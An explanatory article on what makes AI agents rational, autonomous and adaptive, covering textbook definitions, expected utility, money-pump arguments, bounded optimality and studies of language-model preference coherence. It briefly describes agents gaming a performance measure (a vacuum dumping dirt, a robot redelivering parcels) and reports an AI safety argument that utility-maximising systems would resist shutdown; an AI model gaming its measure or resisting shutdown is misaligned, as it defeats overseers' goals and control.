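# Rational, autonomous and adaptive agents: what the terms mean and how the properties trade off

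## What counts as an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The term covers robots, trading programs and, especially since the end of 2024, products that run on large language models. Textbooks organise much of the field around agents and describe good ones as rational, autonomous and adaptive. But the term has no settled definition. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, reported a consensus that autonomy is central to agency, but little agreement beyond that. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reviewed the products then available and found the term used for everything from a single prompt and reply to multi-step customer-support systems.

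### The setting, with a delivery robot

A wheeled robot that carries parcels, laundry and cups of coffee around a house can illustrate the terms "environment", "observation" and "action". It is a household version of the robot that David Poole and Alan Mackworth introduce in *Prototypical Applications*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The robot's environment is the house and whatever is in it: rooms, doors, a staircase, people and perhaps a cat. An observation, which textbooks usually call a "percept", is what the sensors deliver at one moment, such as a camera image, a distance reading or a spoken request. An action is something the robot does that can change the environment, such as turning its wheels, closing its gripper or speaking.

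Poole and Mackworth distinguish a control program's command from the resulting action in *Agents and Environments*, another section of the same book. A command to travel east at one metre per second produces only roughly that speed and direction, because motors are imprecise and messages take time to arrive. The robot may also put the coffee on the right desk but fail to deliver it if nobody is there to drink it.

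The robot's history at a given time consists of every observation up to and including the present one, together with every command before it. With o for observations and a for actions (leaving aside the gap between action and command), the history at time t is

h(t) = o(0), a(0), o(1), a(1), …, a(t−1), o(t)

and a policy is the rule that maps each possible history to the next action, a(t) = π(h(t)). Nothing that the agent has yet to observe can enter into it.

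Poole and Mackworth give a policy for the robot to follow if it also keeps the house stocked with toilet paper. Each day it observes the price and the remaining stock. If fewer than five dozen rolls remain and the price is below 90 per cent of its average over the last 20 days, it orders four dozen. Otherwise, it orders one dozen if fewer than a dozen remain, and nothing if there are more. The same price and stock can lead to different orders on different days, because the policy also depends on the previous 20 days of prices.

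In principle one could write any policy out as a table, with a row for each history. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that shares its title with Wooldridge's, call this table the agent function and distinguish it from the agent program, the code that produces the behaviour. The table grows very fast. Strip the robot down until it can observe only which of two rooms it is in and whether its gripper is full. That leaves four possible observations, and histories of up to ten observations already fill about 1.4 million rows. (The count leaves out past actions, which the observations fix as long as the policy involves no chance.)

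No real robot stores such a table, or even its whole history. It has its current observation and its memory, and at each step its program updates the memory and picks a command. In the toilet paper example, the program could store the last 20 prices. It could instead store a single running estimate of the average, which is easier but gives more weight to recent prices, so the robot would sometimes order on a different day. This simplification changes the policy, and somebody reading the code could easily miss the change.

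To judge one policy better than another, a designer has to supply a performance measure, a standard outside the agent that scores the sequence of environment states. Russell and Norvig want the score to depend on the environment rather than on the agent's opinion of its own work, because an agent that scored itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Their example of a bad measure is the amount of dirt a vacuum cleaner picks up in an eight-hour shift. The cleaner can maximise its score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back out. A delivery robot that earns one point per delivery could likewise carry a parcel back to the hall and deliver it again. Awarding a point for every hour a parcel spends where its owner wants it would remove that incentive. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should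 behave.

### Three definitions, a thermostat and a payroll program

For Russell and Norvig, an agent is anything that "can be viewed" as using sensors to observe its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to affect them. The delivery robot fits this definition, but so does almost everything else, because "can be viewed" only requires that someone describe a thing's inputs as observations, its outputs as actions, and whatever is at the other end as its environment. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, pointed out that every program is an agent on this reading. A thermostat fits the definition because it senses a room's temperature and switches a heater, and a payroll program does because it reads hours and rates of pay and writes payslips. Poole and Mackworth's definition is equally broad, and their examples include a worm, a lamp and a corporation.

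Russell and Norvig accept that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after the keystrokes for 2 + 2, but they write that this would not help anyone understand the calculator. They use the notion of an agent to analyse systems and do not expect it to divide the world into agents and everything else. Poole and Mackworth take a similar view of goals in *Agents Situated in Environments*, where modelling something as having goals is an assumption that suits some purposes and not others. It may suit a drug-sniffing dog at work, while a dog that merely wanders through the scene can count as part of the environment. This position is reasonable, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular product is an agent.

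To draw a sharper line, Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions then in use and proposed their own. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program normally fails on two counts. It runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again, and its payslips do not come back to it as input. The thermostat meets every condition, because the heater warms the room whose temperature the sensor reads. Franklin and Graesser accepted this with some discomfort, and counted bacteria as agents on the same grounds. They also thought that two programs with the same task could differ in whether they are agents. A spell checker that runs on request is typically not an agent, in their view, while one that corrects text as a person types might well be.

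Franklin and Graesser's definition does not clearly separate agents from ordinary programs. A payroll program could start itself on the last day of each month and calculate tax from running totals it wrote the month before. It would then operate over time, and its output would affect its later input. Franklin and Graesser raised the self-starting part of this example as a puzzle for a rival definition from IBM. Excluding the modified program from their own definition would depend on the phrase "its own agenda", which excludes little because they count goals built in by a designer as the agent's own. That is how a thermostat comes to have goals. They also consider a system whose only drive is to consult a man named George and do whatever he says. They place it on what they call the fuzzy boundary, but still class it as acting autonomously in pursuit of its own agenda. Without the agenda, the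 definition describes a feedback loop that keeps running, which is useful to identify but can also be found in a monthly payroll run.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings asked for more. Their "weak notion" of agency, weak in the sense that they expected few people to object to it, consists of four properties:

- autonomy: the agent operates without the direct intervention of people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and its internal state
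- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some communication language
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and does more than respond.

The thermostat has autonomy and reactivity, but it has no social ability and hardly takes the initiative, since it only responds to temperature readings. Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would count as an agent. This case is harder to classify because the answer depends on how strictly one reads the list.

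Wooldridge's later chapter explains why a loose reading of these properties is useless. Goal-directed behaviour is easy to achieve, because every procedure a programmer writes has conditions under which it works and a result it should bring about. Exchanging data is also easy, and millions of computers do it daily. The properties become demanding only when the environment changes during the work or when other parties have their own aims.

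The delivery robot would meet both difficulties on one trip if, while it was carrying a parcel to the study, the door swung shut and the person who ordered the parcel left the house. A robot that only executes its plan would drive into the door, while one that only reacts would turn towards each new noise and never reach the study. Wooldridge thought either kind of system was easy to build but balancing the two was hard, and he called the problem essentially open. Social ability takes more than sending messages. Poole and Mackworth's robot can push doors but not pull them, so it needs help at some doorways from a person who may be busy with something else.

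The payroll program is not an agent on the strict reading. It follows a fixed procedure designed on the assumption that nothing will change before it finishes, and Wooldridge names payroll as work for which a program that follows its instructions literally is entirely acceptable. He handles the thermostat by distinguishing agents from intelligent agents. An agent needs only the capacity for autonomous action, in some environment, towards its design objectives, so a thermostat qualifies. An intelligent agent also needs reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability in the demanding sense, which a thermostat lacks. This distinction suggests resolving the dispute by keeping the definition of "agent" broad enough to include the thermostat and comparing agents by properties that come in degrees.

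### The language-model agent

People now usually use "agent" to mean a language-model agent. A large language model is a program that, by itself, only produces text in response to text. To make it an agent, developers place it inside a second program that runs a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment service, and produces text requesting one of them. The surrounding program runs that tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) summarizes this as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the older vocabulary, the tool results are observations, the tool requests are actions, the growing text is a record of the history, and the model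 and the surrounding program together implement the policy.

Willison hoped that the meaning of "agent" had finally settled, but less than three weeks later quoted an OpenAI press pack that defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". This is close to the IBM definition that Franklin and Graesser had challenged with the example of a self-starting payroll program, and it has the same weakness.

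Mitchell and colleagues offer a better approach, a five-level scale that ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's output. At the second, the output determines which of two branches the program takes. At the third, the model selects a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it also determines what happens next and whether to continue, although people still decide which tools exist. At the highest, the model writes new code and the system runs it. A payroll program that uses a language model to write its cover letters is at the lowest level. The loop that Willison describes begins at the fourth.

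Trading algorithms on financial exchanges raise a newer version of the payroll problem. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that these algorithms lack autonomy because they rigidly execute strategies that people wrote in advance. Such an algorithm would easily pass Franklin and Graesser's test, since it runs all day and its orders can move the prices it reads. Lee and colleagues ask whether the agent is the main place where decisions occur, and a feedback loop does not show that it is.

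### Three properties and one question

Rationality is choosing the action with the highest expected value on the performance measure, given the evidence available. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without direction from a particular party on a particular matter. Adaptivity is changing behaviour in response to experience in order to do better. A rational delivery robot takes a longer route when the short one passes too close to the stairs. If it is autonomous about its schedule, it decides the order of its deliveries without asking. If it is adaptive, it learns how slippery a shiny floor is and when people want their coffee.

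According to Alonso's *Actions and Agents*, an artificial system would have to be both autonomous and adaptive to behave rationally in the software applications now common. Wooldridge's account of ordinary software suggests why. A programmer has to anticipate every action of a conventional program, which tends to crash or do worse in a situation nobody anticipated. People build agents for situations they cannot list beforehand, so they also cannot predict everything the agent will do in them. Wooldridge remarks that learning is undesirable for some applications.

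The people who live with the robot may not care which route it takes to the study, but they will still want to know in advance whether it might start down the stairs with a hot drink while a child is sitting there, regardless of what it has learned since last week. Predictability here means how well an observer can say beforehand what an agent will do, or at least what it will not do. The question is whether an agent can become more rational, autonomous and adaptive and still be predictable in this sense.

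## Rationality: doing the best that the evidence allows

According to Russell and Norvig, whether an agent's choice is rational depends on the performance measure, what the agent knew about its environment beforehand, the actions open to it, and everything it has observed so far. Their textbook first offers a looser definition, in which the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful. In *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, Barnard and Simon (2003) point out that this definition would count any successful agent as rational, and that success and rationality are not always the same.

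### A good choice that turns out badly

Suppose the delivery robot has to take a cup of coffee from the kitchen to the study. The short route goes through a door that the robot cannot open when it is shut. The long route always works, but the coffee is lukewarm when it arrives. If the robot tries the short route and the door is shut, it has to turn back, and the coffee arrives cold. The performance measure gives 10 points for hot coffee, 7 for lukewarm and 0 for cold. In the robot's experience, the door is open nine times out of ten.

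The expected value of an action a, given the history h, is

EV(a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × U(s)

where s runs over the possible results, P is the probability of each result and U is its score. The short route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points and the long route is worth 7, so the robot should take the short one.

If the door is shut today, the robot scores 0 when it could have scored 7. Its choice was still rational, because it had observed nothing that set today apart from other days. Russell and Subramanian argue more generally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the expectation uses the agent's own beliefs.

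A bad choice can also turn out well by luck. Suppose the robot's microphone picks up a slam, and the door is open only 20 per cent of the time after a slam. The short route is now worth 2 points on average. If the robot takes it anyway and finds that the door has bounced open, it scores 10 points, but its choice was still irrational.

The rule also applies to gathering evidence. If the robot could check the door from the kitchen for a penalty of half a point, doing so would give it an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.5 = 9.2 points, slightly more than setting off at once. The same reasoning justifies exploration, where an agent tries something partly to learn from it.

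### From consistent choices to a utility function

In the coffee example, a designer supplied the scores. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that one can also work backwards, from an agent's preferences to a set of scores. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets them out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

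- completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X
- transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z
- independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds
- continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

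The coffee example illustrates the proof. We can set the utility of hot coffee to 1 and of cold coffee to 0. By continuity, there is some chance of hot coffee at which the agent is indifferent between a gamble on hot or cold coffee and certain lukewarm coffee. For the robot that chance is 70 per cent, because it switches to the long route when the chance of an open door falls below this. Lukewarm coffee therefore has a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace lukewarm coffee in any lottery with that gamble, which reduces every lottery to a single gamble between hot and cold coffee. The chance of hot coffee in this single gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where it is higher.

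Somebody who watched the robot choose routes at different odds could therefore work out the designer's 10, 7 and 0, apart from the choice of units and zero point. They could then predict what the robot would do with a lottery it had never faced. This is why the theorem matters for predictability, but it gives an agent no reason to satisfy the axioms. Philosophers have looked for such a reason in what happens to agents that violate them.

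### The money pump

Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an example about a job candidate in 1955 and a corrupt dean. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because A is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, the candidate prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But C pays so much more than A that the candidate prefers C to A, which makes the preferences cyclic.

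The candidate starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to get A back. The full round costs the candidate $60 and ends with the original contract, so the cycle can repeat.

A candidate who knew about all three offers in advance could avoid this by reasoning backwards. They would accept the third swap if they got that far, so accepting the second would leave them with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they stop after the first swap with a contract they like better than the one they started with.

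Gustafsson accepts this objection to the standard version and changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a payment to let the candidate keep A and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if they refuse again, C in exchange for A. The candidate would accept C at the last step, so the second step is effectively a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first step is then effectively a choice between B and A minus the payment. Because the candidate prefers A to B by some margin, they would make a small enough payment. Looking ahead therefore leads them to pay for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

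The money pump argument applies to fewer cases than its users sometimes suppose. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. Someone who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar might be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. These preferences violate transitivity, yet the dean cannot charge the drinker for a swap between two cups they like equally. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's attempt to cover such cases by replacing the options with lotteries.

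### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend. Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, and might still have none if a dollar came with the egg. An indifferent person would take the egg with the dollar, so this person is not indifferent but has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function can represent all its preferences.

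Someone could try to exploit the gap by offering to swap the owner's egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. The owner's preferences allow both swaps, which together would leave the owner a dollar poorer, but do not require both. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who had given up the egg would keep the album rather than take back the egg minus a dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy protects it from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences and never makes it act against a preference.

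Thornley argues that no theorem establishes that advanced AI systems will come to maximise expected utility because they would otherwise be open to exploitation. A common argument in AI safety starts from this claim and concludes that such systems will have reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation, and money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that may be false. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they are also in doubt if his argument for completeness fails.

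Gustafsson's book already contains a reply to policies of this kind. When the second offer arrives, the egg is no longer available, and refusing a swap because of what one used to have means giving weight to a sunk cost. In his view, what is rational now depends only on the options one can still reach. On that assumption, he constructs a money pump that an agent with gaps cannot escape. In terms of the egg and the album, the owner faces up to four choices in order:

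1. pay $1 to keep the egg and end the matter, or go on
2. pay $2 to keep the egg and end the matter, or go on
3. swap the egg for the album and end the matter, or go on
4. keep the egg for nothing, or swap it for the album minus $1.

At the fourth choice, the owner might take either option because of the gap. At the third, the owner should take the album, since continuing might lead to the album minus $1 and could not lead to anything they prefer to the album. At the second, the owner might choose either the egg minus $2 or the album, again because of the gap. At the first, the owner should pay $1 to avoid the risk of paying $2, although they could have kept the egg for nothing.

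Thornley's policy would defeat this scheme as well, because an owner who had refused to pay $1 would not later pay $2. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent's choice may depend on options it no longer has. Gustafsson's objection has some force as a claim about what rationality requires, but less as a prediction about machines, which is what the AI safety argument depends on. A policy maps the whole history to the next action, so a designer can easily make it depend on past refusals by storing them. The greater difficulty for Thornley is that his guarantee assumes an agent that knows which offers are coming, and few traders do. He would fairly blame a loss in that case on the agent's ignorance and not on its preferences, but the agent would still have lost money.

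### Thinking takes time

So far, this section has assumed that calculation takes no time. In practice, a robot that spends ten minutes comparing routes will deliver cold coffee whichever route it picks. The economist Herbert Simon argued that real decision-makers have limited time and limited ability to deliberate, and he studied a strategy called satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level in advance and takes the first option that reaches it. The delivery robot might accept the first round of deliveries that takes less than 20 minutes without looking for the fastest. Russell and Subramanian think satisficing describes many real decision-makers well but doesn't give a general account of how to design an agent with limited computing power. They distinguish four notions of rationality, and chess illustrates the differences.

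A perfectly rational chess program would make the move with the highest expected utility at every instant, as if calculation took no time. No such program exists. A program with calculative rationality eventually returns the move that would have been best when it started calculating. Russell and Subramanian say that in chess this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would lose on time.

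Metalevel rationality applies the same idea to thinking itself, so that the program picks the calculations that best balance benefit against the time and computing power they use. Making that choice also requires calculation, and is often harder than solving the original problem. Simple approximations help, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging programs instead of individual moves or calculations. For a machine M, the best program is

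l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M)

where L(M) is the set of all programs that M can run, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in those environments. The formula needs no separate term for thinking time, because a program that thinks too long causes a worse sequence of events and so gets a lower V. A best program also has to exist. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian cheerfully admit that they cannot yet say which.

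An example with their numbers shows how a slow, exact planner can lose to a faster, rougher one. Suppose somebody is walking down the corridor towards the delivery robot, which must choose a way past before they meet. The robot has three planners. One takes 2 seconds and produces a plan of quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and reaches 0.5, and an exact search takes 7 seconds and reaches 0.7. The robot scores 0 if it has no plan when they meet.

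If the robot and the person will meet in 6 seconds, the exact planner scores 0 and the 5-second planner scores 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality planner that finishes in time. If the person is instead equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the exact planner has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second planner has a 0.5 probability of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 2-second planner before the 5-second one leaves the expected quality at 0.25, because the gain from having some plan sooner exactly equals the loss from getting the better plan two seconds later.

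Bounded optimality makes an agent harder to predict in one respect. An observer who knows a perfectly rational robot's goal and evidence can predict its choice by solving the same problem. To predict a bounded-optimal robot, the observer must also know which shortcuts its program takes and how much time it had. Those shortcuts may not make sense to a person. Russell and Subramanian expect that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

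Under all four notions, an agent's rationality depends on how well it pursues its goal, whatever that goal is. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as part of the problem the designer has to solve. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are also neutral about goals, so an agent that prefers cold coffee to hot can satisfy all of them. Barnard and Simon observe that calling an agent rational is partly praise, but the praise is only for how well its actions serve its goal. If the designer specified the goal badly, a more rational agent will pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

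### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers have tried to infer a language model's utility function from its choices, since nobody writes one into the model as a designer might for the delivery robot. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

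They then gave each outcome x a utility in the form of a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the answers with the formula

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means of two outcomes differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

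Larger models' choices fitted such a function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one the dean exploited, compared with 25 per cent if the choices were made by coin flip. The utility that larger models assigned to a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the recovered preferences were alarming, such as GPT-4o's choices, which implied an exchange of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense.

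In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit to a fixed set of outcomes shows this much. They asked whether the preferences survive small changes to the outcomes. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved version of A over B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making seven-step "ladders". They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100. They compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and counted how often the model's rate of choosing the ladder statement never fell from one step to the next. A drop from 0.50 at the fourth step to 0.48 at the fifth makes the whole sequence fail, even if the rate rises everywhere else.

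On average, 59.5 per cent of sequences passed, and the 16 model configurations ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. The models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so the failures were not simply due to misreading the ladders. Model size did not explain the differences. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.1 per cent. Switching reasoning on helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and the smallest improved from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent.

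The pass rate can be too strict, however, because it counts a drop of 0.02 as a failure even if the model's choices follow the ladder closely overall. The configuration with the lowest pass rate, a GLM-4.5 model that had not been trained to act as an assistant, still followed a steadily rising or falling curve very closely. The measure can also be too generous. A model that chooses the ladder statement at every step passes without responding to the improvements at all, and the curves of the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, were notably flat. The results do show that a utility function fitted to one set of outcomes is an unreliable guide to slightly different ones, but they are weaker evidence of how incoherent each model is.

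Whether coherence grows with capability depends partly on the test. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found fewer cycles in more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on the Quora questions in its test. But some weaker models tended to choose the option in a particular position. Without the models that had a strong bias of this kind, the correlation on the Quora questions was −0.60. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, it was only −0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's reason for keeping the biased models is that their preferences are incoherent whatever the cause. That is true, but a model that always picks the first option has shown no preference among the outcomes, so improving on that is only modest progress towards coherent values. Cycles are also rarer than failures on the ladders, which makes sense because three outcomes picked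 at random from a varied list are usually far apart in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together.

The wording and layout of a question can matter as much as its content. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested surveys meant to measure which culture's values a language model shares, and found that the results changed considerably with how the questions were presented. A model's position on some cultural dimensions also did not predict its position on others. Pooling answers over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes the effect of order from the average but not from the model's individual choices.

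Even a utility function that predicts choices well may not predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese to English. Each task was part of a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in half the cases and low in the other half. If the rankings worked as goals, the models should have written better when a favoured outcome was at stake.

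The models did not produce better work for the favoured outcome. A panel of other language models, which could not see what was at stake, preferred that work in 51.2 per cent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since the panel preferred their work 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt added an appeal to try hard. Their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the sponsor altogether. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those harmful causes because the models' training had probably taught them to avoid such causes, and the drop in quality may reflect that training more than any ranking of outcomes.

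## Autonomy: acting without direction, from whom and about what

The definitions of rationality take an agent's goal as given and don't specify who chose it, who decides how to pursue it, or whether anyone has to approve the steps. "Autonomous" can refer to any of these, so two people can disagree about whether a robot is autonomous even when they agree about everything it does.

### Learning instead of relying on the designer

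In the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. A system that acts entirely on knowledge its designer built in lacks autonomy. They imagine a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. If the manufacturer had known about the trip, it could have added a mechanism to reset the hands to the correct time at the right moment, but Russell and Norvig would attribute the intelligence to the clock's designer.

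Built-in knowledge causes problems when it is wrong. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if somebody removes the ball on the way, the beetle still acts as if it were plugging the nest. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds the sphex wasp, which leaves a caterpillar at the entrance to its burrow, checks inside, and then drags the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again. It will repeat this dozens of times because it cannot learn that its plan is failing.

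Russell and Norvig conclude that a rational agent should be autonomous, and the coffee robot shows why. Its designer told it that the study door is open nine times out of ten, which made the short route worth 9 points, against 7 for the long route. If the robot moved to a house where the door is open only half the time, the short route would be worth 5, but a robot that relied on the designer's figure would keep taking it. If the robot could learn, it might instead treat the figure as ten earlier trips, nine of them with the door open. After twelve trips in the new house, six of them with the door open, its estimate would be (9 + 6) / (10 + 12), or about 68 per cent. The long route is better below 70 per cent, so the robot would switch. If it kept checking the door, the designer's figure would have little effect after 200 trips, when the estimate would be about 52 per cent.

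A rational agent must therefore learn wherever its designer's knowledge falls short, and as it learns, it depends less on its designer. Some built-in knowledge is still useful at the start, since an agent with neither knowledge nor experience could only act at random. Russell and Norvig also allow for an environment that the designer knows completely. An agent there can act correctly without learning, so it can be rational without being autonomous.

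Russell and Norvig say an agent that looks up its actions in a table has no autonomy, because its designer worked out every action beforehand. But a table could hold the learning robot's policy, with a row for every sequence of open and shut doors. A robot using that table would behave exactly like the learning robot, yet only the learning robot would be autonomous by this definition. Autonomy in this sense depends on how an agent arrives at its actions, which an observer cannot always tell from the actions alone.

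Russell and Norvig mention in a footnote that people also call a machine, such as a land vehicle, autonomous when no human is directly controlling it. They describe their own sense as stronger, but an agent can be autonomous in either sense without the other. A clock runs without anyone directing it but learns nothing, while a delivery robot could learn from every trip and still have to ask permission before the next one. *Autonomy*, a paper by Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, reports a similar distinction by the AI researcher Luc Steels. In his view, most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because they cannot form and adapt their behaviour while operating and so remain under their designers' control. Steels's claim is about control by the designer, not about whether the user is also giving the robot orders.

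### From whom, and about what

Autonomy is a relation, as Castelfranchi (1995) argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*. An agent is autonomous from a particular party about a particular matter, and may still depend on another party, or on the same party for something else. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, gives the later version of this theory as a triple (X, Y, B), meaning that agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. Castelfranchi derived autonomy from dependence. As Enoiu and Frasheri (2016) summarize it in *Test Agents*, agent A is not autonomous from agent B with respect to a task T if A lacks the means for T and depends on B to get them.

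The delivery robot can plan its own route, so it is autonomous from its owner in route planning. It depends on whoever is nearby to open a door that it would have to pull. Autonomy can also change over time because, as Enoiu and Frasheri note, an agent may be able to do a task alone at one time and need help with it later, for instance because it is running out of power.

Castelfranchi also considered autonomy from the environment. An agent that turned towards every new noise would lack this, even if no one gave it orders. For autonomy from other agents, he distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns the means, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals. A robot that must deliver a parcel but may choose the route has executive autonomy in that task. A robot with motivational autonomy could also decide whether to deliver the parcel.

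He proposed that an autonomous agent needs control over its own beliefs and goals, and that each needs a different kind of protection. The agent should change its beliefs only when it finds new information relevant and credible, and should adopt another agent's goal only if doing so serves its own interests. Promises and threats may therefore change its goals, but they cannot change its beliefs. Offering the robot an extra hour on the charger might get it to carry another parcel, but it won't persuade the robot that the study door is open.

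Enoiu and Frasheri separate self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to decide on one's own goals. (Many writers use "self-directed" for an agent that can choose its means as well.) A washing machine is self-sufficient once someone has loaded and started it, but it doesn't decide what to wash or when. Someone who decides to write a paper but can't finish it without a co-author is self-directed but not self-sufficient. In their book chapter *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe argue that an agent can depend on others for a particular goal and still be autonomous.

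They disagree here with Castelfranchi's definition, under which the writer would not be autonomous from the co-author about the paper. The disagreement matters for design because making a robot more capable is different from letting it decide more. A stronger arm would make the delivery robot more self-sufficient, but its owner would still control every trip. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, argue that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but may also give the agent powers and resources that increase it. For example, if the people in the house agreed to hold doors open for the robot, it might have to keep to their timetable but could reach more rooms.

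### Goals from an agent's own motivations

Luck and his colleagues call an agent autonomous if it generates its own goals. In their hierarchy, an object has attributes and abilities, and an agent is an object that serves a goal. That goal may belong to somebody else, so a knife becomes a person's agent when that person cuts a steak with it. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates goals. Greed is a motivation rather than a goal because it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about, as robbing a bank does.

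They represent a motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength is fixed or variable. The delivery robot could have a motivation to keep the house tidy, with a fixed strength of 0.5, and another to stay charged, with a strength that rises from 0 to 1 as the battery drains. If the robot acts on the stronger motivation, it tidies until the battery is half empty and then generates the goal of reaching the charger. Two such robots could do different things in the same room if one had less charge.

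This makes autonomy easy to build. A programmer could make the delivery robot autonomous with two numbers and a comparison, and Luck and colleagues say that a robot riveting panels onto an aircraft would be autonomous if it had motivations such as hunger and achievement. Their agents can also "generate" a goal by retrieving it from a stored collection of known goals, which is close to choosing from a list. The definition does capture the possibility of refusal. Unlike a cup, which cannot refuse to hold tea, an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only if that serves its own motivations, so anyone who wants its help has to persuade it.

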